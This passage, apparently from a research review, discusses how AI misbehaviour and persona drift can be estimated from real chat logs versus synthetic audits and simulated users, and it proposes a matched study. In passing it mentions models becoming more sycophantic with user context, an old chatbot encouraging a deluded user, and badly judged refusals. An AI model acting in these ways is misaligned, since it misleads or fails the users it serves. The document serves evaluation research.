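Outsiders can use WildChat in place of ChatGPT traffic. Williams and colleagues regenerated the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent OpenAI traffic. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five models and found a correlation of 0.65 between forecast and actual rates. In 95% of cases, the forecast was within a factor of 11 of the actual rate. That is too imprecise for estimating exact rates, but it is enough to distinguish a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000, even with conversations that are two to three years old.

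The method failed on misbehaviour connected with tools and long tasks, which WildChat contains little of. Its errors there were about 37 times as large as for other misbehaviour. Drift estimates are likely to have a similar problem, because about 67% of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages. A researcher who wants long prefixes from WildChat has to select them deliberately and accept a much smaller sample.

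Sheahan and Carroll also offer a rare comparison of real prefixes with fully synthetic audits. They had GPT-5.4 judge how models from four companies replied to 10,000 WildChat prompts, then compared the resulting ranking with published scores from Petri, a synthetic audit. The two methods put 53 of the 55 pairs among the 11 shared models in the same order. A synthetic test can evidently rank models much as a test built on real conversations does, even though Petri's invented scenarios look nothing like WildChat.

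That agreement doesn't validate Petri's rates. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both scores could depend largely on common faults, such as made-up facts and badly judged refusals, which are rarer in better models. If so, the agreement would be weak evidence about a specific trait like persona drift.

### The recorded user cannot react

None of these replay methods show how a user would react to the new model's replies. Suppose a new model answers a deluded user calmly and suggests calling a friend. A real user might calm down, argue or leave. In a replay, the next prefix still contains the old chatbot's encouragement and the user's delighted answer to it. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), which uses replays to study how a model's earlier replies affect its later ones, states that such effects hold only for the recorded user messages and leave out any later change in what the user does.

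Feeding the recorded user messages to the new model one at a time doesn't solve this. As *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) explains, a small difference in the first reply can make the later messages meaningless. If the old model offered three recipes and the new one offers only one, a request for the third makes no sense. The researchers therefore keep the whole history fixed and score only the last reply, as Moore and colleagues do.

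A fixed history brings in another model's habits. *CONFETTI* (2025), a test of how well models call software functions, warns that the model under test can imitate the recorded replies, which makes it look better in later turns than it is. In a drift test, steady recorded replies would make an unsteady model look steady, while GPT-4o's romantic messages could pull a model into a state it would never have reached by itself.

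The effect can be large enough to change a ranking. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) took five real role-play conversations and kept every user message and plot event, but prepared a good and a poor version of the chatbot's earlier replies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro after the good version and below it after the poor one. *TurnFlow* (2026) also reports large effects in both directions when models continue conversations taken from another model. Five conversations are a very small sample, but ranking models for drift on prefixes from a single old chatbot would be unwise.

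Simulated users react to whatever the target model writes, though often not as a person would. An evaluation can combine them with real sessions by starting from a real prefix and letting a simulator continue for a few turns. The history is then mostly genuine, and the conversation can still change course when the new model behaves differently from the old one.

### A matched study that nobody seems to have run

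The most direct check would compare the same model's drift in real sessions and in matched synthetic dialogues. No published study seems to have done this. *AgentPersonaBench* (October 2026), a benchmark for simulated users, still lists a comparison with matched records of real use as future work.

Two studies come fairly close to checking drift estimates against real sessions. In one, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain and Park (2025) gave models two weeks of real context from each of 38 people. Models tended to agree with the user more with this context, and a stored user profile raised agreement most, by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models also became more sycophantic after synthetic context unconnected with any user. This resembles the finding that unrelated coding sessions shift a model as much as the matching one. But the synthetic contexts weren't imitations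 of the 38 people's conversations, so the comparison can't show how accurate an imitation would be.

*PRISM-X* (2026) compared how people and simulated users behaved when talking to the same models about the same subject areas. On a 10-point scale of flattery towards the assistant, people averaged 1.18 and simulated users 3.41. Scoring the assistants' replies in both sets of conversations for persona drift would come close to the missing study, if the conversations are long enough.

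A full version could work as follows.

1. **Choose real sessions with a model that is still available.** ThoughtTrace includes recent models, though its sessions are short. A company can use its own logs. The sample should be random within each type of conversation, to avoid the selection effect in *DelusionEval*.
2. **Check the environment.** Regenerate some of the logged replies with the same model and compare their scores with the originals. If they differ, a missing system prompt or memory is distorting the test, and no simulated user can put that right.
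3. **Make a synthetic partner for each session.** A simulator receives a summary of the real user's goal and talks to the same model for the same number of turns. In both conversations, the model is then responding to its own earlier replies, and nobody has to borrow a history.
4. **Measure drift in two ways.** At the same turns in both conversations, ask a copy the same questions about the model itself, as in *ContextEcho*. Have judges who don't know which conversation is synthetic score the ordinary replies too.
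5. **Subtract within pairs.** If dᵢ is the drift in pair i, the error of the synthetic estimate is the average of dᵢ(synthetic) − dᵢ(real). Report it for each type of conversation and each stage.
6. **Run the simulator twice on the same goals.** The difference between the two runs shows how much of the error is noise.

The two measures in step 4 would help locate a fault. If the answers to the fixed questions agree but the ordinary replies differ, the simulated users are probably asking for different things than real users do, and a better mix of messages may fix this. If the answers to the fixed questions also differ, the synthetic history has changed the model in a way the real history did not.

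The study needn't be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average error δ at the usual 5% level, it needs about

n = 7.85 s² / δ²

pairs, where s is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. In *ContextEcho*, the gap for Sonnet 5 had a standard deviation of 0.11 between sessions. If synthetic dialogues vary as much and matching doesn't reduce the variation, s is about 0.16, and detecting an error of 0.05 points takes around 80 pairs. Because some people will contribute several sessions, 150 would be safer. Models with more variable drift would need more.

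Matching synthetic and real dialogues by number of turns deliberately ignores differences in when users leave. A second set of synthetic dialogues, in which the simulator ends the conversation, would show how much these differences add to the error. For people in crisis, the real sessions have to come from existing logs.
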